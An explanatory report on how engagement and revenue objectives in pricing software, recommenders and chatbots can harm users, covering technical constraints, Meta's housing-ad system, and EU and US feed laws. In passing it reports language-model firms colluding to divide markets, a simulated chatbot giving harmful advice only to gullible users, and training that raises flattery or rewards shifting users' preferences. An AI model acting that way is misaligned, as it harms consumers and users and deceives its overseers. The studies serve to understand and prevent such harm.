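Language models can also collude without fixing prices. *Institutional AI* describes a 2024 experiment in which simulated firms selling several goods divided the market by specialising in different products. The firms had persistent memory but no direct way to communicate. The paper also cites work by Affonso (2026) on shoppers who delegate purchases to an AI assistant. In that work, platforms and sellers independently learned complementary ways to exploit the assistants' biases, which left consumers worse off.

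These simulated markets are much simpler than real ones. They have a few firms, fixed costs and no new entrants, and the firms often use copies of the same model, which may make similar decisions. In a real shop, a manager might also override a price that looked too high. But automatic repricing is already widespread on marketplaces such as Amazon's, where much of the competition is between programs.

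### German petrol stations

The best-known field evidence comes from Germany, where petrol stations must report every price change to the authorities. Pricing software that its suppliers described as using artificial intelligence became widely available there in 2017. Stephanie Assad and three other economists used the price records to study its effects.

The researchers had no list of the stations that bought the software, so they looked for sudden changes in how often a station altered its price and how fast it responded to rivals. They treated stations with several such changes as adopters. Because adopters may differ from other stations, the researchers also used adoption by the rest of a station's brand to predict whether that station would adopt.

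In a 2020 working paper on petrol stations that adopted pricing software, margins did not rise at stations with no competitor nearby. Where two stations competed, margins did not change if only one adopted the software, but rose by 28 per cent if both did. On a margin of 8 cents a litre, that would add a little over 2 cents, or about €1.10 for a 50-litre tank. The increase began about a year after both had adopted, which suggests that the programs took time to learn not to undercut each other.

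The pattern fits weaker competition better than it fits improved estimates of demand, which should also have helped stations without competitors. But the economists could not see the software, and neighbouring stations may have bought it from the same supplier. Some of the effect could therefore have come from a shared program, as Calder-Wang and Kim found for rents, rather than from two programs learning separately.

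After the stations adopted the software, prices rose for drivers who had two stations to choose from, because neither station would undercut the other. Drivers with only one station within reach were already captive and paid no more than before.

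## Technical limits on an objective

A company can keep a revenue or engagement objective and still limit what its software does to meet it. It can add a penalty, which subtracts points from the software's score for an unwanted result, though enough extra revenue can outweigh the penalty. It can also impose a constraint, which rules out any action that would push the unwanted result past a fixed level, however much revenue the action would bring.

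### A cap on the gap between two prices

In the earlier example of two groups of buyers, the seller charged captive users 60 and mobile users 35. Suppose a new rule lets the two prices differ by at most 10. If mobile users pay m, captive users pay m + 10, and the seller's profit is

(m − 10)(90 − m) + (m − 20)(100 − 2m)

This is highest when m is 40.

| | No limit | Gap of at most 10 |
|---|---|---|
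| Price to captive users | 60 | 50 |
| Price to mobile users | 35 | 40 |
| Seller's profit | 2,050 | 1,900 |
| Captive users' surplus | 800 | 1,250 |
| Mobile users' surplus | 225 | 100 |

Captive users gain 450, while the seller loses 150 and mobile users lose 125.

If the rule allowed a price gap of 11 instead of 10, profit would rise to about 1,919. At the limit of 10, each extra unit of permitted gap is worth about 20 to the seller, a value called the Lagrange multiplier. The seller would gain roughly the same amount by evading the rule by one unit, for example with a coupon for mobile users that the rule does not count. This incentive lasts as long as the rule does and grows as the rule gets stricter, from about 7 when the permitted gap is 20 to 33 when the prices must be equal. If inspectors catch one breach in ten, the fine for a one-unit breach at the limit of 10 must exceed 200 to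 make evasion unprofitable.

A penalty of 20 for each unit of difference between the two prices would also lead the seller to charge 50 and 40, but a penalty of 10 would lead to prices of 55 and 37.5. If both groups doubled in size, the seller would gain twice as much from widening the gap, so the penalty of 20 would also lead to 55 and 37.5, while the constraint would still lead to 50 and 40.

### Letting training find the penalty

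Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that machine-learning engineers too often use fixed penalties for requirements that should not be negotiable. Nobody knows the right penalty in advance, and testing each guess can take a full training run. Fixed penalties also make it easy to relax a requirement unnoticed, because lowering a penalty looks like tuning the software, while raising the permitted price gap from 10 to 15 visibly changes the rule.

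For some problems, no fixed penalty can replace a limit. Suppose software must choose x between 0 and π/2 to make cos x as small as possible while keeping sin x at or below 0.5. The answer is π/6. If engineers replace the limit with a penalty of c × sin x, the software chooses π/2 for any c below 1, which breaks the limit. For any c above 1, it chooses 0, where cos x is largest.

A better method adjusts the multiplier during training, raising it when the software exceeds the limit and lowering it when the software is below the limit. In the price example, the multiplier starts at 0, and each adjustment adds half of any excess over the permitted gap. The first gap is 25, which is 15 over the limit, so the multiplier becomes 7.5. The gap then falls to about 19.4, and the multiplier rises to 12.2. The multiplier settles at 20, so nobody has to guess the right value in advance.

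Ramirez and colleagues tested both methods on a small classification task in which the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70 per cent. They tried 20 widely spread values. None produced an average of 70 per cent when used as a fixed penalty, though a finer search might have found one that did. When the same values set how fast the multiplier adjusts, 15 of the 20 reached the target, with 84 per cent accuracy, compared with 74 per cent for the nearest fixed penalty that met the minimum. The adjustment added about 5 per cent to training time. They accept that a penalty is suitable when the goal is a preference rather than a requirement, and that software can satisfy a constraint on its training data but break it with new users.

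Constrained reinforcement learning applies the same idea to a system that acts over many steps. Training increases the reward signal while keeping the expected value of another measure within a limit. Qingpeng Cai and colleagues used it at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, to increase watch time while maintaining other responses, such as shares and downloads. The method therefore works in a commercial recommender, but they used it to protect other kinds of engagement, not users' sleep or well-being.

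A limit on average harm can allow the harm to be concentrated on a few users. A chatbot allowed to give harmful advice in 2 per cent of conversations could harm only the gullible 2 per cent of users, as the simulated chatbot learned to do. A separate limit for gullible users would forbid this, but only if the developers could identify them.

### Guardrail metrics and holdout groups

A guardrail metric limits what a company releases, not how it trains the software. Its effect depends on how managers treat uncertain results. Suppose a test estimates that a new feature raises late-night use by 0.2 per cent, with a margin of error of 0.5 percentage points, and the company's limit is 0.5 per cent. A rule that blocks only statistically significant rises would allow the feature, although the true rise could be 0.7 per cent. A stricter rule would block the feature until a larger test showed that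 the rise was below the limit.

Small harms can also accumulate. If fifty changes in a year each raise late-night use by 0.15 per cent, all of them pass even a strict guardrail of 0.2 per cent, but together they raise late-night use by almost 8 per cent. A company can detect this by keeping a small random share of users, called a holdout group, on the old version for months and comparing them with everyone else.

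Google has used long experiments to measure how people's habits change. *Focusing on the Long-term* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) found that people who saw poor search advertisements learned to click on fewer of them. The company then halved the number of advertisements in mobile search. In that case, the long-term measure favoured both users and revenue. Users' interests and revenue can diverge when users cannot leave, because poor service may not reduce use or revenue even after a year.

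A holdout group also cannot show which of the fifty changes caused harm. On a social network, it may understate the total harm, because people on the old version still receive posts and messages from friends on the new one.

### Results for the worst-affected users

Suppose a change reduces use after midnight by 2 minutes for 95 per cent of users and raises it by 18 minutes for the other 5 per cent. The average falls by 1 minute, so a guardrail on the average would allow the change, but a guardrail on each group would block it.

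LinkedIn's experiments, described earlier, are good evidence that averages hide such differences. But results for a small group are noisier. If a group contains 5 per cent of users and its responses vary as much as those of all users, its margin of error is about four and a half times theirs. And if analysts test 40 groups that a change has not affected, about two will appear to differ at the usual 5 per cent level. A company can reduce false alarms by naming the groups in advance and repeating any test that finds harm. It also has to check whether each group is better off, because making everyone worse off can satisfy a rule that only compares groups.

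### A constraint in use: Meta's housing advertisements

Meta's Variance Reduction System is a rare example of a deployed constraint with published results. In 2022 the U.S. Department of Justice alleged, in *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, that Meta's algorithms discriminated in determining who saw housing advertisements. Meta settled, paid the maximum civil penalty of $115,054 and agreed to build the system.

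Meta runs an auction each time it can show someone an ad. An ad's score rises with its bid, its quality, and the likelihood of a click, as predicted by Meta's models. These predictions can lead Meta to show a housing ad mainly to one group, even when the advertiser targets everyone equally.

The system compares each group's actual share of an advertisement's impressions (the times Meta shows it) with an expected share. The expected share is the group's proportion of all advertisements that the targeted audience saw in the previous 30 days. Then

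variance = ½ × the sum of the differences between expected and actual shares, ignoring signs

If men and women should each receive half the impressions, but men receive 40 per cent and women 60 per cent, the variance is 10 per cent. A machine-learning model then raises or lowers bids to reduce the variance.

Meta and the Justice Department agreed on what share of advertisements must meet the limits. For example, variance by race must be no more than 10 per cent for 81 per cent of housing advertisements with over 1,000 impressions. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) reported that 85.5 per cent of these advertisements met that limit between May and August 2024. Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and pays, worked from totals that Meta supplied. Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) presents an earlier verification as a step towards a fairer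 advertising system.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the system without Meta's help in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. They ran 36 pairs of identical advertisements for products such as golf and hair care, and labelled one advertisement in each pair as housing to switch on the constraint. In all 18 pairs that measured race, variance was above 10 per cent without the constraint and below 10 per cent with it. But across all 36 pairs, the constrained advertisements reached 9.8 per cent fewer people on average and cost 12 per cent more per person reached.

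The result for reach is firmer than the result for variance. Imana and colleagues could not see the expected shares, so they estimated them from the average of the constrained advertisements, which partly guarantees that those advertisements will look close to the target. They also spent only $20 on each advertisement, so the results may differ for large campaigns.

In four of six comparisons, the hair-care advertisement reached fewer people in both groups, an effect researchers call levelling down. Upturn's *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (2025) also warns that Meta can meet its targets this way. A constraint on only the gap between groups permits levelling down, which a second constraint on total reach would prevent. Imana and colleagues instead tried dividing an advertiser's budget, which reached more people in every group than Meta's system did and cost less.

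The agreement has two other gaps. It counts impressions rather than people, so showing an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman counts as equal. It also gives each advertisement the same weight, however many impressions it receives. In a sample of political advertisements, the largest 19 per cent received 79 per cent of the impressions. If housing advertisements are similar, Meta could exempt most impressions and still meet the 81 per cent target, although there is no evidence that it has done so.

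### Staying close to a trusted model

Developers often limit how far training can move a chatbot from an earlier model they trust. They do this by subtracting a penalty from the reward signal, based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the new model's probabilities differ from the old one's. If b is the weight on that penalty, the best trade-off between two replies gives

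new odds = old odds × e^(difference in reward / b)

Suppose the trusted model flatters a user 1 per cent of the time, and flattery earns 1 point more than honesty. Training raises the rate to about 7 per cent when the penalty weight b is 0.5, and to 60 per cent when b is 0.2. The penalty reduces the effect of a bad reward signal but does not correct the signal.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large model's scores to stand in for true quality and trained chatbots on a less accurate imitation of those scores. As the chatbots moved away from their starting point, the large model's scores first rose and then fell, which supports limiting that distance. But the KL penalty, which discourages moving further away, worked much like stopping training early and did not produce better chatbots at a given distance.

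A model can also stay within a limit on average divergence while treating a small group of users very differently. If the trusted model gives a harmful reply 1 per cent of the time, a model that always gives that reply has a divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6, from the trusted model. If it always gives the reply to 2 per cent of users and treats everyone else as before, the average divergence is only about 0.09. Developers who checked only the average could conclude that the chatbot had barely changed.

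### Removing the reward for changing users

Some researchers try to stop a system from improving its results by changing what users want. Suppose a man clicks on 60 per cent of the cooking videos he sees and 50 per cent of the videos of people quarrelling, but a week of watching quarrels would raise his click rate on them to 80 per cent. If a feed shows him ten videos a week for two weeks, showing only cooking would get 12 clicks and showing only quarrels would get 5 + 8 = 13. Training the system on total clicks over both weeks therefore favours quarrels, although he preferred cooking at the start.

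Training only on immediate clicks is a simple remedy that can fail, even though it would select cooking, which earns 6 in the first week, over quarrels, which earn 5. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines auto-induced distributional shift as a change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs, such as a change in users' tastes. The paper shows that training on immediate results can hide the incentive to cause this shift, but a second selection process can bring the incentive back.

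In one test, agents played a game in which defecting earned an extra half point immediately but lost a full point in the next round. Agents trained on immediate reward learned to defect, as intended. The researchers then trained many agents together and regularly replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. Agents in large groups often learned to sacrifice immediate reward for later gains. A company does something similar if it trains a feed on immediate clicks but keeps whichever version has the most users a month later.

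Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by repeatedly moving each agent to a different copy of its environment, so that another agent collected the later gains. Moving the agents worked in the simple tests but not in a simulated news recommender, where selecting the best performers raised accuracy and also changed users' interests faster and further.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose predicting how a recommender will change users' preferences before a company releases it. They train a model of users on past choices and simulate how preferences would develop under the new system. They then compare the result with "safe shifts", such as how preferences would change if the recommender chose items at random. During training, the recommender receives a higher reward for an item that would also have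 appealed to users with their original preferences or with those they would have developed under random recommendations.

In simulation, this raised a combined score for all three kinds of appeal from 6.33 to 16.05, while engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call that drop slight, but a 30 per cent fall would worry most companies. The new system was also trained to increase the combined score, so the rise is weaker evidence that users would be better off. More usefully, a recommender trained only on the learned model of users did almost as well, scoring 15.52 when tested on the simulated users themselves. But the simulation was designed to reward manipulation, and random recommendations are a doubtful standard for healthy change, since a love of opera discovered through a good recommendation would look like a problem.

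*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) removes the reward for changing users' preferences instead of penalising the change. It builds on *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019), which draws a system's actions, surroundings and objective as points joined by arrows. A system can have an incentive to control users' preferences if a path of arrows runs from its actions, through those preferences, to its objective. A path-specific objective leaves out gains that arrive along that path.

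In the video example, training would score both weeks as if the man still clicked on 50 per cent of quarrels. Quarrels would get 10 clicks and cooking 12, so the feed would choose cooking. If his tastes changed for another reason, the feed could still respond. But if he had clicked on 65 per cent of quarrels from the start, the feed would show him quarrels and his taste for them would still grow. Removing the incentive is therefore safe only if the system is unlikely to do harm by accident.

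Farquhar and colleagues tested their objective in a version of Krueger and colleagues' news simulation. The objective slowed the change in users' interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and added less than 15 per cent to training time. Interests still shifted, because the simulated users came to like whatever they saw, and even random recommendations changed their interests somewhat. To use the objective with real users, a company would need a causal model of them and would have to decide which of their beliefs and tastes the system should not be rewarded for changing.

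### Vulnerability, proxies and thresholds

Finding out who is addicted, depressed or lonely is intrusive and gives a company information it could exploit, but the company can measure harm to a vulnerable group without labelling every member. Meta keeps no record of users' race. For its housing system, it estimates race from surnames and postal districts and adds random noise to the totals, Guidehouse reports. No similar proxy exists for addiction, so a company would need something like a confidential questionnaire for randomly chosen users in each half of an A/B test, though people in distress might be less likely to answer. Limits that apply to everyone, such as a maximum price gap or stake, don't require a company to find out who is vulnerable, but they also restrict people who need no protection.

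Every guardrail is a proxy, as the housing agreement's use of impressions shows, so a system can satisfy it while leaving users worse off. The Lagrange multiplier indicates how serious this problem is. There is little to gain from exploiting the guardrail when the multiplier is near zero, but the larger it is, the more the objective can gain from any flaw in the measure. A company can add measures and keep some of them out of training and release decisions, so that nobody has a reason to improve those numbers for their own sake. This makes a false pass less likely but cannot rule it out.

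The hardest objection to technical limits is that the firm usually chooses the threshold. Meta voluntarily extended its system to job and credit advertisements, but Imana and colleagues found that variance stayed above 10 per cent whether they labelled a test advertisement as a job or a credit advertisement. A voluntary tool may also reach few people. According to National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation* (2026), an internal document showed that 1.8 per cent of teenagers used Instagram's "Take a Break" feature.

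An outsider can set the threshold instead, as the states did with Meta's two-hour default for teenagers. Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States Over Alleged Harms to Children* (2026) reports that an independent auditor, chosen by Meta and a committee of states, will check compliance. Such checks need to continue for as long as the company has an incentive to evade the limit. The U.S. Department of Justice said that court oversight of Meta's system for housing advertisements would run until 27 June 2026, but Meta can still profit after that date from showing advertisements to the people most likely to click.

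## Laws on how feeds are ranked and designed

Laws can set limits on a feed instead of leaving them to the company that profits from it. The European Union has gone furthest with its Digital Services Act (DSA), which puts the strictest duties on platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, including TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and YouTube.

### Duties under the Digital Services Act

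At least once a year, a large platform must assess the "systemic risks" its service creates, including risks to minors and to users' physical and mental well-being. The assessment must cover its recommender system, and the platform must take reasonable, proportionate and effective steps to reduce the risks.

The platform must also state the main parameters of its recommender system in its terms and conditions, including the criteria that matter most in choosing what a user sees and why some matter more than others. The Act does not require it to publish the weights. In the earlier example of the baby photo and the school complaint, a new weight on comments reversed the order of the posts, but the platform could have listed its parameters as "likes and comments" both before and after the change.

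Finally, the platform must offer at least one version of each feed that does not rely on profiling, which means using personal data automatically to predict someone's interests or behaviour. This rule restricts the data a feed may use, but not the objective it is optimised for. TikTok's version shows videos that are popular in the user's area and around the world. Such a feed can still favour the videos that get the most clicks and viewing time from other users.

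### The February findings on TikTok's design

The European Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest platforms, opened an investigation of TikTok in February 2024. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (European Commission, 2026) presents its first conclusions about the app's design, covering infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender system. In the Commission's preliminary view, constantly rewarding users with new videos puts them in "autopilot mode", which may lead to compulsive use.

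The Commission relied on TikTok's own risk assessments, its internal data and documents, its answers to requests for information, published research and interviews with experts on subjects such as behavioural addiction. It said that TikTok had disregarded important signs of compulsive use, including how long minors spend on the app at night and how often users open it. As with ChatGPT, how often people open the app can indicate a habit that isn't apparent from total minutes.

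The announcement contains no figures, so the public cannot tell how much night-time use TikTok recorded or how much of it the design caused. To prove the charge about risk assessment, the Commission only has to show that TikTok left out evidence that a competent assessment would have included, which is much easier than proving that infinite scroll made anyone ill.

The second charge is that TikTok's safeguards do not work. The Commission considers the screen-time tools too easy to dismiss and says that parental controls require time and skill from parents. It suggested that TikTok gradually disable infinite scroll, introduce effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender system.

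Computer Weekly reported that TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them by every available means. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine the company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, reportedly hoped for revenue of $186 billion in 2025 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). The maximum fine on that revenue would be about $11 billion.

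### The November findings on rabbit holes

The European Commission's preliminary findings of 6 November 2026 concern what TikTok's For You feed shows, as well as how long it keeps people watching. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which interacting with one kind of video brings more of the same. The Commission considers this harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image, especially for minors and vulnerable adults.

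According to Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny*, the algorithm allegedly treats watching or liking a video as a sign of interest. A user with an eating disorder who repeatedly watches weight-loss videos would therefore get more of them, which may make the disorder worse. TikTok has measures to diversify the feed and a "not interested" button, but the Commission found that the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to users' explicit choices.

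An invented example shows why the "not interested" button may achieve little. Suppose each weight-loss video that a girl finishes adds 1 point to the topic's score in her feed, and each press of the button subtracts 3. If she finishes eight videos and presses the button twice, the score is still up 2 points. Her viewing has counted for more than her stated preference, even though she asked not to see the videos she could not stop watching.

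The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on explicit preferences, stop using watch time to choose recommendations, make the controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly. Of the proposals in these cases, these changes come closest to altering what a feed is optimized for. YouTube adopted watch time in 2012 because clicks were a poor proxy for satisfaction, and the Commission now considers watch time a poor proxy too, at least for users in distress. Many users never press a button to give feedback, so without watch time the system would have less information about what they enjoy.

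TikTok could also take viewing time out of the ranking formula but still use A/B tests to pick whichever formula produces the longest sessions. In experiments by Krueger and colleagues, selecting the best performers restored an incentive that training had hidden, which suggests that these A/B tests could have a similar effect.

TikTok told Reuters that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and distorted the platform's architecture and its commitment to safety, according to Engadget's *The EU accuses TikTok's 'rabbit hole' algorithm of breaching its content rules*. TikTok also said it gives users direct and intuitive control over what they see.

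### Other findings, and what remains open

Neither set of findings has yet led to a final decision or binding commitments. The advertising transparency part of the same investigation closed with binding commitments in December 2025, according to IT-Online's *European Commission calls out TikTok's 'addictive' algorithm* (2026). Cecilia Isola, a researcher quoted by Stokel-Walker, expects the case to take time because appeals in earlier cases have lasted a year or more.

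On 24 July 2026 the European Commission also sent TikTok preliminary findings about minors' accounts, according to IDPC's *European Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026). TikTok lets 16- and 17-year-olds with public accounts appear in strangers' feeds. The Commission wants it to stop recommending minors' videos to other users. This is a sensible response to the danger that Meta's staff documented when Instagram recommended teenagers to suspected groomers.

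In July, the European Commission preliminarily found Instagram and Facebook in breach of the Digital Services Act over the same four features it objected to in TikTok's case (*Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). According to Şeker (2026), in *AB'den Facebook ve Instagram'a "bağımlılık yapan tasarım" suçlaması*, Meta, too, had disregarded information it held about how long children use its apps at night. Erkul Dayanç (2026), in *EU says Meta's 'addictive' Facebook, Instagram design may breach Digital Services Act*, reported that the Commission wants autoplay and infinite scroll off by default, effective breaks and recommendations driven less by engagement. An earlier preliminary finding, described in Digital Watch's *Meta faces EU Digital Services Act breach finding over under-13 access*, concerns access by children below Meta's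 own minimum age.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act reaches this far. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis of the Meta finding "contestable" and the decision largely strategic and symbolic. The Act requires effective measures against risk but doesn't mention infinite scroll, so a court will probably have to decide how specific a redesign the Commission can demand.

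### The AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerability

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies if the aim or effect is to materially distort the person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It could cover feeds, games, betting apps and chatbots. Companies that break it can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

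A feed might learn that a 14-year-old keeps watching after midnight if it shows her dieting videos. Her age is a listed vulnerability, and nobody at the company needs to have intended to harm her, because an effect is enough. It is less clear whether the feed "exploits" her age. A feed that ranks videos identically for children and adults may hurt children more without using their age. "Exploits" fits better if the feed has learned that teenagers respond unusually strongly to certain videos and shows them more of those.

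A longer session is not enough to show material distortion. A similar phrase in EU consumer law means impairing someone's ability to make an informed choice enough that they make a decision they otherwise would not have made. Netflix's better recommendations increased viewing, but perhaps because subscribers found programmes they liked. To distinguish distortion from this kind of increase, a regulator would need evidence such as users trying and failing to cut down, or setting limits on themselves when given the chance.

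Significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and harm to one person is enough. This standard suits engagement objectives well because their effects may be concentrated in a small group of users. If a new ranking adds an hour of late-night viewing for 2 per cent of teenagers and changes nothing for the rest, the regulator can build its case on the 2 per cent, provided it can identify them and show what harm the lost sleep caused.

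An engagement objective could therefore meet the tests, though having one is not itself a breach. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the ban give the example of a game that analyses each child's behaviour and uses personalised, unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play.

The list of vulnerabilities covers only age, disability and social or economic situation, which leaves gaps. The simulated chatbot that encouraged harmful habits only in gullible users clearly exploited a weakness, but gullibility hardly fits any of these categories. Whether loneliness and addiction fit is arguable. The rule would apply more clearly to a bookmaker whose software timed free bets for the payday of customers living in poverty, since poverty is an economic situation and gambling losses are financial harm.

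### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act. According to National Law Review's *The Digital Fairness Act*, breaking the proposal's rules on addictive design would be an unfair practice even if an authority could not show that the design was likely to distort an average consumer's decision.

Companies would have to let adults switch off four kinds of feature, as listed in Legal 500's *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (2026):

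- autoplay and other uninterrupted viewing without regular stopping points
- notifications unrelated to the user's own activity
- rewards for using the product at set times or more often
- features that simulate a personal relationship

Minors should not get these features at all. A separate proposal, the EU KIDS Act, would set more specific rules for children, and the companies it covers would be exempt from this part of the Digital Fairness Act.

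The list covers streak counters and some companion chatbots but not personalised ranking. Critics in the European Parliament also object to leaving the features on until someone turns them off. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* reported that the Social Democrats want non-personalised recommendations by default and that the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak called the opt-out a "historic mistake". The low use of Instagram's "Take a Break" tool supports their objection, because it suggests that few people would find the switch and be protected by it.

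On 4 December, Kennedy van der Laan's *European Commission Publishes Proposal For The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) noted that the proposal still had to go through the EU's legislative procedure, so Parliament and the member states may change it.

### Minors' feeds in California and New York

California and New York have simpler rules than the DSA. Their legislators decided which kind of feed is risky and restricted it for minors, instead of asking each company to assess the risk. California has since passed a second, stricter law.

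| Law | Age covered | What it restricts | Current force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 976 | Under 18 | Personalised feeds without a parent's consent, with a default limit of one hour a day | A judge refused to block the feed rules in August 2026. An appeal followed |
| California AB 1709 | Under 16 | Personalised feeds and autoplay | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a court blocks it |
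| New York SAFE for Kids Act | Under 18 | Personalised feeds, and notifications between midnight and 6 a.m., without a parent's consent | Takes effect on 25 January 2027 |

New York's 2024 law depended on rules from the attorney general, which came out in July 2026. Hunton's *New York Attorney General Releases Final Rules for SAFE for Kids Act* explains that the law covers platforms whose monthly users spend at least 20 per cent of their time on "addictive feeds", which select users' posts using stored information about a person or device, or that person's past interactions. Search results and private messages do not count. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes Rules For The SAFE For Kids Act* adds that posts from accounts a user chose to follow do not count either, and that the state can take companies to court only after 24 July 2027.

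A platform may not shut out a minor whose parents refuse consent and must provide the content without the addictive feed, according to Mondaq's *New York's Final Rules For Kids Set A New Benchmark*. A teenager who depends on an app because their football team organises everything there can therefore keep using it.

AB 1709's penalty can reach $50,000 for each affected child, according to Mint's *Meta, Google and TikTok sue California over new law*, so a violation affecting 10,000 children could cost a company up to $500 million. Google, Meta and TikTok sued on 4 November, arguing that the law violates the First Amendment and Section 230 and overrides parents' choices. International Business Times UK's *Google, Meta and TikTok Sue To Block California Law* reported that no court had ruled by 6 November. TikTok said that bookshops and television networks also select content for their audiences'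 tastes, according to Boston 25 News' *Google, Meta and TikTok sue California over law designed to protect children*.

### Whether a personalised feed is speech

SB 976 has already survived two rounds in court. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and X challenged the law. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let the feed rules take effect but blocked a rule on hiding like counts (Nelson, 2025, *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice's Attack on California's Addictive Feed Regulation*, EPIC). In November 2025, TikTok, Meta and Google brought their own suits (Batt and Dinçer, 2025, *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup*).

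On 5 August, Judge Edward Davila refused the companies' request to suspend the feed rules while the case continued (Davila, *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026). According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, he accepted that removing posts about self-harm expresses a value, but held that a personalised feed is "merely a mirror" of users' perceived interests. In his example, a platform recommends cat videos because its software predicts that the user will watch them, whether or not anyone in the boardroom thinks cats are good. *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (MLex, 2026) reported on 22 August that he also refused to suspend the rules during the companies' appeal.

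Davila's mirror metaphor is imperfect because people at Facebook decided that a comment was worth thirty likes, and that decision changed what users with the same habits saw. But a company that picks the number because it increases visits is not obviously expressing an opinion, so his conclusion may still hold. His reasoning also gives platforms a way to avoid regulation, since a company could mix some editorial standards into its ranking and claim that the whole feed is now expressive.

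In February 2026, a federal judge blocked a Virginia law that limited under-16s to one hour a day on each social media service. CNA's *Judge blocks Virginia law restricting social media for children* reported two of her objections, that everyone would have to verify their age and that children could not watch more than an hour of science or church programmes that they could watch freely elsewhere. California's SB 976 has so far succeeded in court. Its feed rules are easier to defend because they restrict a method of selecting posts and leave the posts available. The Ninth Circuit's decision will not bind courts in New York, which is in a different circuit.

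### Evidence on feeds without profiling

These laws are based on the assumption that users will be better off without personalised ranking, but there is little evidence for this. Most participants in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X had been using the algorithmic feed although a chronological one was available, and switching off the algorithmic feed did not significantly change their well-being.

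In a larger test with Meta, published in *Science* in 2023, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave consenting adults chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram for three months around the 2020 US election. Participants spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both, but less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political attitudes did not change significantly.

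The evidence therefore gives some support to laws meant to reduce time spent, but little to laws meant to improve mental health or the information people get. Neither experiment included children or a service like TikTok, where most videos come from strangers. Chronological order would change such a service far more than it changes Facebook. Laws in New York and California require platforms to turn off the personalised feed by default for minors unless a parent agrees, so they could affect many teenagers who would never have looked for the non-personalised option that the DSA requires.

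### What outsiders can check

A ban on using personal data is fairly easy to test from outside the platform. A regulator can set up two accounts for imaginary 15-year-olds who follow the same people, have one linger on dieting videos and the other on football, and compare their feeds over several weeks. Because feeds also vary by chance, the regulator needs a second pair of accounts that behave identically to each other. If the first pair's feeds differ much more than the second pair's, the platform is probably still using past behaviour. The same method could check whether TikTok had stopped using viewing time, provided the accounts' likes and follows matched.

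Age checks are harder to verify. If a platform wrongly classes 5 per cent of its million minors as adults, 50,000 keep the personalised feed, and test accounts would not show how many real children are affected. New York requires an approved third party to certify the method each year and companies to keep the results for ten years, which helps. Age checks also affect adults. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that California's newer law could threaten anonymity and expose people to more surveillance, Mint reported. New York tries to limit that risk by requiring companies to delete the information they collect for age checks promptly and use it only for that purpose.

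The Digital Fairness Act would require an off switch. Inspectors can confirm in minutes that one exists, but only the company knows how many people use it. To judge whether recommendations have become "less engagement-driven", inspectors would need the ranking weights, A/B test results and the targets managers set. To apply the AI Act's test of significant harm, they would need similar records broken down by age, along with evidence about users' health.

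The DSA at least lets the Commission demand such records, as it did from TikTok. Independent researchers depend on what platforms let them see, and in October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had also failed to give them adequate access to public data.
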